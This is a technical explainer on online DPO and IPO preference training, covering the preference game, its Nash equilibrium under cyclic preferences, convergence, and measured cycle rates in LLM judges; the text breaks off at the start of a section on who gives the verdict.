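# Online DPO and Online IPO: Fresh Sampling, Convergence to Equilibrium and Stability over Long Runs

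## Preferences, policies and the preference game

Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) and online identity preference optimisation (online IPO) are methods for fine-tuning a large language model on pairwise comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a judge picks the better one, and a training step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The judge can be a person or a second model that imitates people's choices. The original, offline versions of both methods train on a fixed set of comparisons. The online versions sample each new pair from the current model, so the training data change as the model changes.

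The minimum of an offline loss stays the same throughout training. In online training, each update changes the comparisons used for the next one, so the model is in effect competing with a copy of itself. When people's preferences rank the responses from best to worst, the top-ranked response wins this contest. When the preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more often than not), every response loses to some other response, and the sensible target is a mixture of responses that nothing beats on average, called a Nash equilibrium. Online IPO or online DPO might have this equilibrium as a fixed point and still never converge to it, and a proof of convergence for a toy problem with three responses may not carry over to a real language model.

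### Policies and the price of changing them

A prompt x is the text that the model has to answer, and a response y is one complete piece of text that it could return. The model's policy, π(y | x), is the probability it assigns to each possible response to a given prompt, and training changes these probabilities. The definitions below treat each prompt separately, so π(y) is short for π(y | x). With a cap on length, the set of responses is finite but extremely large. The worked examples use only two or three responses.

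The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that training penalises the policy for moving away from, usually the checkpoint where fine-tuning starts. The standard measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence of a policy from the reference is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the reference spreads its probability evenly over three responses, the policy (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has a divergence of about 0.70, and a policy that always returns the same response has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10. The regularisation strength τ determines how heavily divergence is penalised. A large τ keeps the policy close to the reference, while a τ near zero leaves it almost unconstrained.

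### Preferences, with scores and without

The preference function p(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to y'. Since p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1, p(y ≻ y) = 1/2. Averaging over responses extends the notation to policies, so p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from the policy μ, and p(π ≻ μ) is the probability that a response drawn from π is preferred to one drawn from μ.

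Most work on preference training adds an assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a score r(y), and only the difference in scores matters:

p(y ≻ y') = σ( r(y) − r(y') ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is a strong assumption. It fixes the strength of preferences as well as their order, because the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C with odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. The assumption also rules out cycles, since A cannot score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. Yet pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each judge's rankings are perfectly consistent, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows with an example of three judges.

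### The offline DPO and IPO losses

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a two-stage recipe. Developers first fit a score r to the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. They then search, by reinforcement learning, for the policy that maximises the expected score minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). The second stage has an exact solution on paper,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / τ ),

where ∝ means "proportional to, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read this formula backwards. If the best policy follows from the score, the score follows from the policy: r(y) equals τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant that cancels in every comparison. So the policy can serve as its own reward model, and one ordinary classification loss replaces both stages.

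Both losses depend on a single quantity. For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, let

h = log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) )

This gap measures how much training has favoured the winner over the loser, relative to the reference policy. At the start of training it is zero. The losses, averaged over the dataset, are

DPO: −log σ( τ h )

IPO: ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ.

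DPO always rewards a larger gap, but by less and less as the gap grows. Its weight on a pair is proportional to σ(−τh), the probability that the policy's implied scores currently assign to the wrong answer. This probability is about 0.05 when the policy confidently orders the pair correctly (τh = 3) and about 0.95 when it is equally confident in the wrong order (τh = −3). IPO instead sets a target gap of 1/(2τ) and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. At τ = 1 the target is 0.5, which multiplies the reference policy's winner-to-loser probability ratio by about 1.6. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 and the factor is about 148.

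The difference matters most when the labels are one-sided. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, where they analyse a case with two responses, a uniform reference policy and judges who always choose the first response. DPO's gap then grows without limit and the policy becomes deterministic, whatever the value of τ. IPO stops at a probability of σ(1/(2τ)) for the first response, which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. Labels can be one-sided even when judges disagree. If judges prefer one response 80% of the time and the dataset holds three comparisons of the pair, all three go the same way more than half the time. In the researchers' small simulation with three responses and one label per pair, DPO moved all its probability to the unbeaten response at every τ tested, while IPO stayed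 near the reference when τ was large.

That is a real defect of DPO on thin data, but it does not make IPO the better trainer in general. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat both as standard classification losses on the same gap, logistic for DPO and squared for IPO. They found similar trade-offs between regularisation and performance for the whole family, once each loss had its own well-chosen regularisation strength. The same number means different things in the two losses. With two responses, a uniform reference and a true preference of 0.8, τ = 1 leaves DPO at a probability of 0.8 for the better response and IPO at 0.57. (The β of Tang and colleagues equals τ for DPO but 2τ for IPO, which adds to the confusion.)

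### IPO against a fixed opponent

Suppose that both responses in every pair come independently from one fixed distribution μ. IPO then has a clean interpretation. It maximises the win rate against μ, minus the usual penalty:

p(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the policy that does so is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ μ) / τ )

The formula has the same form as the one for the two-stage recipe, with the score replaced by the chance of beating a draw from μ. It doesn't require the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it also applies to cyclic preferences. If q is the policy on the right-hand side, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the objective equals a constant minus τ KL(π ‖ q). The optimum is unique because this KL divergence is zero only when π = q.

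A squared loss on single win-or-lose labels also leads to this policy, though the reason is less obvious. Each label pulls the gap between two responses toward 1/(2τ) or −1/(2τ), depending on which response won, so the average target over many labels is (p(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ. When preferences are cyclic, the policy cannot meet all of these pairwise targets, because it assigns one number to each response and the differences between those numbers must sum to zero around any loop. The least-squares solution assigns each response its average target over opponents drawn from μ, which is p(y ≻ μ)/τ up to a constant, as the formula requires.

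The result needs μ to cover every response that π_ref can produce. If μ never samples some response, the loss does not determine that response's probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses where μ samples only the first two, and infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO optimum is the score-based policy, regardless of μ. Otherwise, the optimum has no equally simple formula, and Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution that supplied the pairs.

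### The preference game

IPO's optimum depends on the opponent μ, which for an offline dataset reflects how the data happened to be collected. Munos and colleagues propose to remove this dependence with a preference game, in which the opponent also chooses its policy. Player one picks π and receives p(π ≻ π'), and player two picks π' and receives 1 − p(π ≻ π'). In training, one model plays both parts.

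A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that one policy is enough to describe an equilibrium, because the game treats both players alike. No other policy beats this policy more than half the time. It is called the von Neumann winner in work on learning from pairwise choices, and *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the term "minimax winner" from social choice theory.

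Such a policy always exists. Let v be the highest win rate that player one can guarantee against any opponent. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, player two can hold player one's win rate to v. The players have the same options and payoffs, so player two can also guarantee v, and the two guarantees must add up to 1. Hence v = 1/2, and the policy that guarantees it is an equilibrium. If a single response beats every other more often than not, the equilibrium policy always chooses it.

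Munos and colleagues give an example that favours the equilibrium over the policy that maximises a fitted score. Three groups of judges, each indifferent about most pairs, have pooled preferences that form a cycle. With equal groups, the equilibrium plays each response a third of the time. If one group shrinks by ε, the equilibrium moves only slightly, to (1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε). The policy with the highest Bradley-Terry score jumps, always playing the first response if ε is slightly positive and the second if ε is slightly negative. The comparison slightly overstates the equilibrium's advantage, because the score maximiser has no penalty and any positive τ would smooth the jump. As τ shrinks, however, the score maximiser approaches a single response, while the equilibrium remains a mixture.

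The two targets can also differ when preferences contain no cycle. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the scores are 0, log 9 and log 2 and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, but the policy must play the first response twice as often as the second. The mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0) then has the highest expected score, yet the policy that always plays the third response beats it with probability 50/99. This margin is too small to matter in practice, but the example shows that under a constraint, and by extension a penalty, the policy with the highest average score can differ from the one that is hardest to beat.

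### Two cycles for working by hand

In the even cycle, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 0.8. It belongs to a family of cases that Chen, He and colleagues (2026) use in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* to study repeated training. Every response beats the uniform mixture (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) with probability (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 1/2. No reply does better than 1/2, so the uniform mixture is the equilibrium.

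The lopsided cycle runs in the same direction but with unequal strengths: 1 beats 2 with probability 0.6, 2 beats 3 with probability 0.9, and 3 beats 1 with probability 0.7.

| Response | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against the uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.433 |

To find the equilibrium, write the policy as (a, b, c) and work out how far above 1/2 each response scores against it. Only the margins matter:

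response 1: 0.1b − 0.2c

response 2: 0.4c − 0.1a

response 3: 0.2a − 0.4b

At an equilibrium none of these can be positive, so b ≤ 2c, 4c ≤ a and a ≤ 2b. Together these give a ≤ 2b ≤ 4c ≤ a. The chain begins and ends with a, so every step is an equality and a = 2b = 4c. The probabilities add up to 1, so the only equilibrium is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7).

Response 2 has by far the best record against the uniform mixture, yet it gets only 2/7 of the equilibrium weight. Its record comes from beating response 3 by a wide margin, and an opponent at equilibrium rarely plays response 3. In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two. Response 1 gets the most weight because the match between responses 2 and 3 is the most one-sided.

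With the same numbers, training IPO once on pairs from the uniform mixture, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, gives the closed-form policy (0.18, 0.69, 0.13). Response 1 beats this policy 54% of the time, so training against a fixed opponent does not reach the equilibrium here.

### The game with a penalty

Real training keeps the penalty, so the game that matters for DPO and IPO includes it. In the regularised game, player one receives

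p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

Each player pays for leaving the reference policy and collects what the other pays. Hold the opponent fixed at π', and player one faces exactly IPO's problem with μ = π', so the best reply is proportional to π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π')/τ ). An equilibrium is a policy that is the best reply to itself:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π) / τ )

The policy now appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation no longer gives the policy directly and must be solved for it. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, derive the equation by finding where online IPO stops changing the policy.

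The regularised game always has an equilibrium, because the minimax argument extends to payoffs that curve the right way, and a KL penalty does. It also has only one. Suppose that π and ρ both satisfy the condition. Take logarithms and subtract:

log π(y) − log ρ(y) = [ p(y ≻ π) − p(y ≻ ρ) ] / τ + constant

Multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over all responses. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π). The right side becomes

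[ p(π ≻ π) − p(π ≻ ρ) − p(ρ ≻ π) + p(ρ ≻ ρ) ] / τ = ( 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 ) / τ = 0

The two quantities are nonnegative and add up to zero, so both are zero and π equals ρ. Munos and colleagues prove the general statement similarly. The argument works for any τ > 0 but fails at τ = 0, because without the penalty a game can have many equilibria. For example, if two responses tie with each other and beat all the others, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

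The penalty makes the equilibrium unique but usually moves it. At (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) in the lopsided cycle, every response wins half the time, so the exponential factor is the same for all three and the condition reduces to π = π_ref. The penalty therefore leaves the unregularised equilibrium unchanged only if the reference policy equals it. This happens in the even cycle with a uniform reference, where the equilibrium is uniform at every τ.

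### The duality gap

The duality gap of a policy is the amount that two players who both use it could gain, added together, by switching to their best replies. In the unregularised game the best reply can always be a single response, and the gap is

2 × max_y p(y ≻ π) − 1

The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the even cycle, a policy that always returns response 1 loses to response 3 with probability 0.8, so its gap is 0.6. In the lopsided cycle, the uniform mixture loses to response 2 with probability 0.6, so its gap is 0.2. In the regularised game, the gap is 2τ KL(π ‖ q), where q is now the best reply to π, so it is zero when the policy is its own best reply.

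For a language model, the maximum runs over every possible text, which is too many to search. If a response wins 60% of its comparisons with the policy's own output, the gap for that prompt is at least 0.2. Failing to find such a response does not prove that the gap is below 0.2, because the search may have missed one.

### Resting point, average policy, final policy

A claim that a method "finds the Nash equilibrium" can mean different things. The weakest meaning is that the equilibrium is a stationary point, so a policy that starts there stays there. Average-iterate convergence means that the mixture of all policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium, even if the individual policies do not. Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy itself approaches it.

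In the even cycle, the average policy can be close to equilibrium while the final policy is far from it. In this example, the reference policy is uniform, τ = 0.1, and each round solves IPO exactly on pairs from the previous round's policy. The uniform mixture is a stationary point of this procedure, but here the starting policy always returns response 1. After one round, 95% of the probability is on response 3, which beats 1. After two rounds, 93% is on response 2, which beats 3. After three rounds, 91% is back on response 1. The final policy has a duality gap of about 0.5, while the average of the policies from the three rounds is (0.32, 0.34, 0.34), with a gap of about 0.01.

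Running more rounds does not fix this. Chen and colleagues (who write β for 1/τ) prove that for a range of settings that includes this one, the iterates keep oscillating and never converge, even when they start very close to the uniform mixture. The average does well here partly because the example is symmetric. General guarantees for averages exist only for particular procedures, such as fictitious play, in which each player replies to the mixture of all the opponent's past policies. Other guarantees come from the theory of regret minimisation, where, as Munos and colleagues note, the average can converge while the policies circle the equilibrium.

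The distinction matters for language models because a developer who deploys the average has to store every past model and pick one at random for each response, whereas the final policy is a single set of weights. Munos and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence to the regularised equilibrium for their algorithm, Nash-MD, but the proof assumes the policy is a table with one freely adjustable probability per response.

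## Checking the preferences for cycles

Without a penalty or ties, the equilibrium of the preference game is a mixture only if the preferences contain a cycle. A developer can therefore check for cycles before worrying about convergence to a mixture. Even if the preferences contain a cycle, the equilibrium is a single response when that response beats all the others.

### Where cycles come from

The simplest cause is disagreement. Suppose that three annotators rank responses A, B and C to the same prompt:

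| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose annotator 1 ranks A above B above C, annotator 2 ranks B above C above A, and annotator 3 ranks C above A above B. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. No score can reproduce this cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, that if there are no ties and no cycles, some score orders every pair as the majority does.

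With three responses, a population is a mix of the six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues simulated such mixes and found a cyclic majority in about 6% of them. They also prove that when at least three annotators draw rankings at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, even if some responses have a bounded advantage over others.

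That theorem describes a small panel, though. In its ranking model, a random annotator places y above y' with probability λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(y')), where λ is the weight of a response. This is the Bradley-Terry model with r = log λ, which has no cycles. The theorem's cycles arise by chance, from which few annotators are on the panel. For a cycle to persist as the panel grows, the annotators must include groups with systematically different rankings, as in the table.

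A majority vote over criteria can produce cycles, just as one over annotators can. If the table's rows stood for accuracy, brevity and tone, a judge who chose whichever response won on more criteria would have cyclic preferences. A fixed weighted sum of scores cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each response a single score. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applied majority voting to language models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, using metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length in place of annotators. It found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. However, it searched every combination of three out of six metrics, so each subject had many chances to produce a cycle, and it compared models rather than responses.

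A language model acting as the judge can also contradict itself. One reason is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that the model may also switch between several orderings, each internally consistent, so that its pooled answers form a cycle as the three annotators' votes do.

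### Telling a cycle from noise

To look for cycles, sample n responses to a prompt, compare every pair, and let s(y) be the number of responses that y beats. A triple is free of cycles exactly when one member beats the other two, so the number of cyclic triples is

n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ_y s(y)(s(y)−1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by its largest possible value. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate it when there are too many pairs to compare them all. If the pairs shown to the judge are chosen purely at random, the share of cyclic triples among the fully compared triples is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples.

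A judge who flips a coin for every pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. Single labels can also produce many cycles when the population's preferences have none. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that A beats C 69% of the time. With one label per pair, 22% of such triples come out cyclic. Under Bradley-Terry, cycles are equally likely to run in either direction, so a clear excess in one direction is evidence against the model. Establishing that the population's preferences are cyclic requires repeated judgments of each pair, until all three majorities are clear.

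Repeated runs also distinguish two kinds of unreliable judge. Pokharel and colleagues point out that one judge can be consistent within each run but rank the items differently every time, while another can repeat the same cycle in every run.

### How common cycles are

Evidence on human preferences is limited. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the preferences as a whole did not form a complete ranking. These results are averages over many prompts, which can hide cycles on individual prompts.

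A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot have cyclic preferences, even if the people whose preferences it was trained on do. An online run that takes its labels from such a model will therefore not encounter cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preferences as partly intransitive but uses a Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to them, and its data pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that conflict with a trusted reward model.

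Most measurements of cycles concern language models that compare two responses directly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took answers to the AlpacaEval instructions from triples of models and showed each judge every pair in both orders. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human judgments of long answers to questions, but tested only model judges for cycles.

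| Study | Judge | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence of summaries) | four models | 0.8–4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |

The studies are not directly comparable. Jahan and colleagues, for instance, treat a triple as untestable when one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, which leaves fewer transitive triples to count. The judges in the table are also well behind current frontier models, and weaker judges tend to produce more cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo produces cycles at close to the rate expected from coin flips, and the order of the answers affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging both orders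 instead of picking one at random cut the number of cycles by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias is not the only cause.

More careful reasoning does not necessarily reduce cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that letting the judge reason step by step made it more accurate but also made its preferences more cyclic, and Xu and colleagues also found more cycles.

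Even a low rate of cyclic triples can affect many documents. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if 1% of triples were cyclic and the cycles fell independently, about 43% of documents would contain at least one. Gupta and Kumar found cycles in 33% to 50% of documents when the criterion was coherence. The cycles also cluster. For one judge, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic on a single document.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurement closest to online training, because all the responses to a prompt came from the same model. On 100 held-out prompts, it measured how often the judge's preferences contained a cycle and how often no response beat all the others. Both became frequent as the number of responses per prompt grew. Asking the judge about each checklist item separately reduced both problems but did not remove them. Cycle rates from leaderboards may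 understate the rate in online training, because responses from one policy tend to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo's cycles in Xu and colleagues' study were most common when the three models were closely matched.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Real preferences can combine an overall ranking with some cyclic behaviour. We can separate the two using the log-odds s(y, y') = log( p(y ≻ y') / p(y' ≻ y) ). Under Bradley-Terry, these are score differences, so they sum to zero around any loop. With three responses, the cyclic part of each comparison is a third of the sum around the loop, and subtracting it leaves a set of score differences.

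In the lopsided cycle, the log-odds are 0.41 for response 1 over 2, 2.20 for 2 over 3, and 0.85 for 3 over 1. They sum to 3.45, so the cyclic part is 1.15 per match. Subtracting this leaves −0.74, 1.05 and −0.30, which rank response 2 first, response 1 second and response 3 last. A policy that maximised this score alone would always return response 2, even though response 1 beats it 60% of the time.

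Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle, as *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C only 55% of the time, the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.61 rather than zero, but A still beats B and C, and B beats C.

For a language model, a network has to predict both parts for responses it has never seen. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), replaces each response's score with a vector v(y) and sets the log-odds to v(y)ᵀ W v(y'), where the matrix W makes the result change sign when the responses are swapped. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this model cannot always represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members. With two-dimensional vectors, the responses lie on a circle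 and each one beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. A response that beats every member of a cycle would need them all within the same half-turn, but responses within a half-turn have a clear order and cannot form a cycle. Extra dimensions help, but for any fixed number of dimensions the model still fails for some cycle.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y')

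A response with a high enough score ranks above any cycle. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid outperformed both a Bradley-Terry model and the General Preference Model, with a modest gain of 1.23% on a small Gemma model. This result does not show how many cycles real preferences contain.

### What the equilibrium recommends

Social choice theorists call a response a Condorcet winner if it beats every other response. When a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium always returns it. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response only when that response is a Condorcet winner. This is because if a policy always returns y and no other response beats y more than half the time, y must beat every other response. When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses.

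In one example with four responses, response 1 beats 2 with probability 0.51, 2 beats 3 with probability 0.51, and 3 beats 1 with probability 0.54, but response 4 beats 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The coefficient of consistency is only 0.5, yet the equilibrium always returns response 4. Margins this thin have little effect once there is a penalty. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium returns response 4 only about 29% of the time. So for DPO and IPO, a preference's strength relative to τ matters as well as its direction.

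Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium still excludes clearly inferior responses. The Smith set is the smallest set of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. Suppose that a policy sometimes returns a response from outside the set. Remove those responses and rescale the rest. The new policy breaks even when the old one returns a response from inside the set and wins more than half the time when it does not, so the old policy was not an equilibrium. (If the old policy never returned a member of the set, any member would beat it.)

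*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) works out which transformations of the preference probabilities keep the equilibrium inside the Smith set. The class is broad, so the probabilities need not be exact, but the payoffs must satisfy certain antisymmetry conditions that several current preference models do not guarantee. Position bias can break the symmetry between p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y), and averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses restores it.

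### Is the equilibrium the right target?

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the equilibrium. It shows that the equilibrium coincides with the maximal lottery, a voting rule that returns a probability distribution over the options. In the paper's main example, two voters rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue wins every head-to-head vote, but standard reinforcement learning from human feedback favours red, because red is preferred in seven of the voters' individual pairwise comparisons and blue in six.

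They tested this by training copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 2,048 synthetic comparisons between colours. The standard method returned red almost every time, while a self-play method that targets the equilibrium returned blue. When they removed green, the standard method switched to blue. On a three-way cycle, self-play returned each colour about a third of the time, while the standard method settled on one arbitrary colour. Choosing among three words is much simpler than generating open-ended text, but the experiment confirms that the two methods' targets differ in trained models as well as in theory.

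The equilibrium is also largely unaffected by clones, which are near-copies of an option. This matters because language models can phrase the same answer in many ways.

One objection is that blue may not deserve to win, because two of the five voters rank it last and nobody ranks red last. The equilibrium depends only on head-to-head results, so a broadly acceptable compromise can lose. Defenders of the equilibrium can point to what happened when green was removed. A rule that rewards a good overall record also lets green, which no voter ranks first, decide between red and blue.

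A second objection is that the mixed equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, fails to do so whenever there is a Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium always returns A. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth transformation of the payoffs makes the equilibrium match people's preferences exactly. Adding a penalty reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because no single value of τ works for every prompt. With two responses and a uniform reference, the regularised equilibrium matches a 60/40 split at τ = 0.25 but an 80/20 split at τ = 0.22. Whether this counts against the equilibrium depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues worry mainly about questions of opinion. On a factual question, a model that gave a popular wrong answer in proportion to its support would be no improvement.

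Others treat cycles as errors to remove. *ELSPR* (2025) cleans the judge's training data to make its preferences more transitive. This makes sense if the cycles are the judge's mistakes, but if a cycle reflects several coherent orderings, cleaning discards real disagreement. Gupta and Kumar also found that reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove cycles did not consistently improve agreement with human rankings. If the cycles are only noise among nearly equal responses, mixing those responses does little harm.

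Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether people's choices between pairs of texts reveal what they want, since a good answer in one context can be inappropriate in another. That doubt applies equally to reward models fitted to the same comparisons.

### Several criteria at once

A single preference function hides which criterion decided each comparison. Zhang and colleagues keep the criteria separate, with a preference function p_k for each criterion k, and ask for a policy that holds up under the worst criterion against the worst opponent. The value of a policy on a prompt is

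V(π) = min over k and π' of [ p_k(π ≻ π') + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref) ]

and a policy that maximises the average of V over prompts is a maximum-entropy Blackwell winner. (They write β for τ.) Only the opponent pays the penalty, which keeps it close to the reference policy.

Ordinary self-play does not solve this problem, because it relies on the minimax theorem, which fails here. Suppose A always beats B on accuracy, B always beats A on brevity, and there is no penalty. If the opponent commits to a policy first, the learner can copy it and win half the time on each criterion. If the learner commits first, the opponent can return A and choose accuracy, or return B and choose brevity. The learner's best choice is an even mixture of A and B, which guarantees a win only a quarter of the time.

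PROSPER avoids training an opponent because, for a given policy and criterion, the opponent's best reply has a closed form, proportional to π_ref(y') exp( −p_k(π ≻ y')/τ ). The algorithm estimates V for each criterion from samples of the current and reference policies, selects the worst criterion for each prompt, and uses a squared-loss regression to shift probability towards responses that do well on it. If the regressions are accurate and the reference policy covers the solution, the shortfall in V shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. This guarantee applies to some policy produced during training, not necessarily the last.

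Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, and its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts with a model as judge, rose from 42.4 to 49.2. A baseline that merges checklist scores into one weighted score reached 42.5, and a version of PROSPER with a single overall verdict reached 44.2. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, the single-verdict version scored slightly higher than the full method, 38.2 against 37.6. Separate criteria therefore helped on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval, and neither benchmark isolates the effect of cycles. Optimising for the worst criterion also lets a badly worded checklist item steer training on its prompt.

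## Generating fresh comparisons from the current policy

Whatever shape the preferences have, an online run collects them by repeating a short cycle. Calandriello and colleagues use this one for both online IPO and online DPO:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt, sample two responses, y and y', from the current policy.
3. Ask a preference model for p, the probability that y is better than y'.
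4. Take one gradient step on the IPO or DPO loss.
5. Start again with the updated policy.

Offline training skips steps 2 and 3 but uses the same loss.

Online training is not always on-policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. Training is online if new data keep arriving while it runs. A developer who generates responses to 20,000 prompts, labels them and then trains on them for hours is training online, but only the first update is strictly on-policy.

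### Prompts and responses

The choice of prompts can have a large effect on online DPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran online DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Training only on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model as judge, cut the model's accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on a mixture of chat and maths prompts, with an automatic answer checker for the maths, raised it from 47.4% to 57.3%. The checker can rank two answers only if one is right and the other wrong, so about half of the maths prompts in each batch produced no usable pair.

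The simplest choice is to draw two independent samples per prompt. This matches the theory, in which both responses come from the same policy. Strictly, the match requires a sampling temperature of 1, which Lanchantin and colleagues used. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. At T = 0.7, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes 2.7 times as likely. With IPO, the policy then trains against a sharper version of itself and stops at the best reply to that version instead of to itself. The difference is probably small compared with the judge's errors.

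The main alternative is to sample many responses and keep only the best and the worst. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes this as an algorithm called iterative DPO. Offline DPO first produces a starting policy. In every later round, the current policy generates eight responses to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers form a training pair. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes the same scheme with sixteen responses. *TS-Align* (2024) gives the usual argument for the scheme, which is that pairs with a large difference in score are more useful to DPO than randomly sampled pairs.

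But this selection changes the problem being solved. Suppose a policy spreads its probability evenly over three responses, which the reward model ranks A, B, C. Sixteen draws contain all three 99.5% of the time, so nearly every training pair is A against C. The policy learns that A is better than C but gets little information about where B belongs. IPO's closed-form optimum also no longer applies, because it assumes the two responses are independent draws.

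### Who gives the verdict

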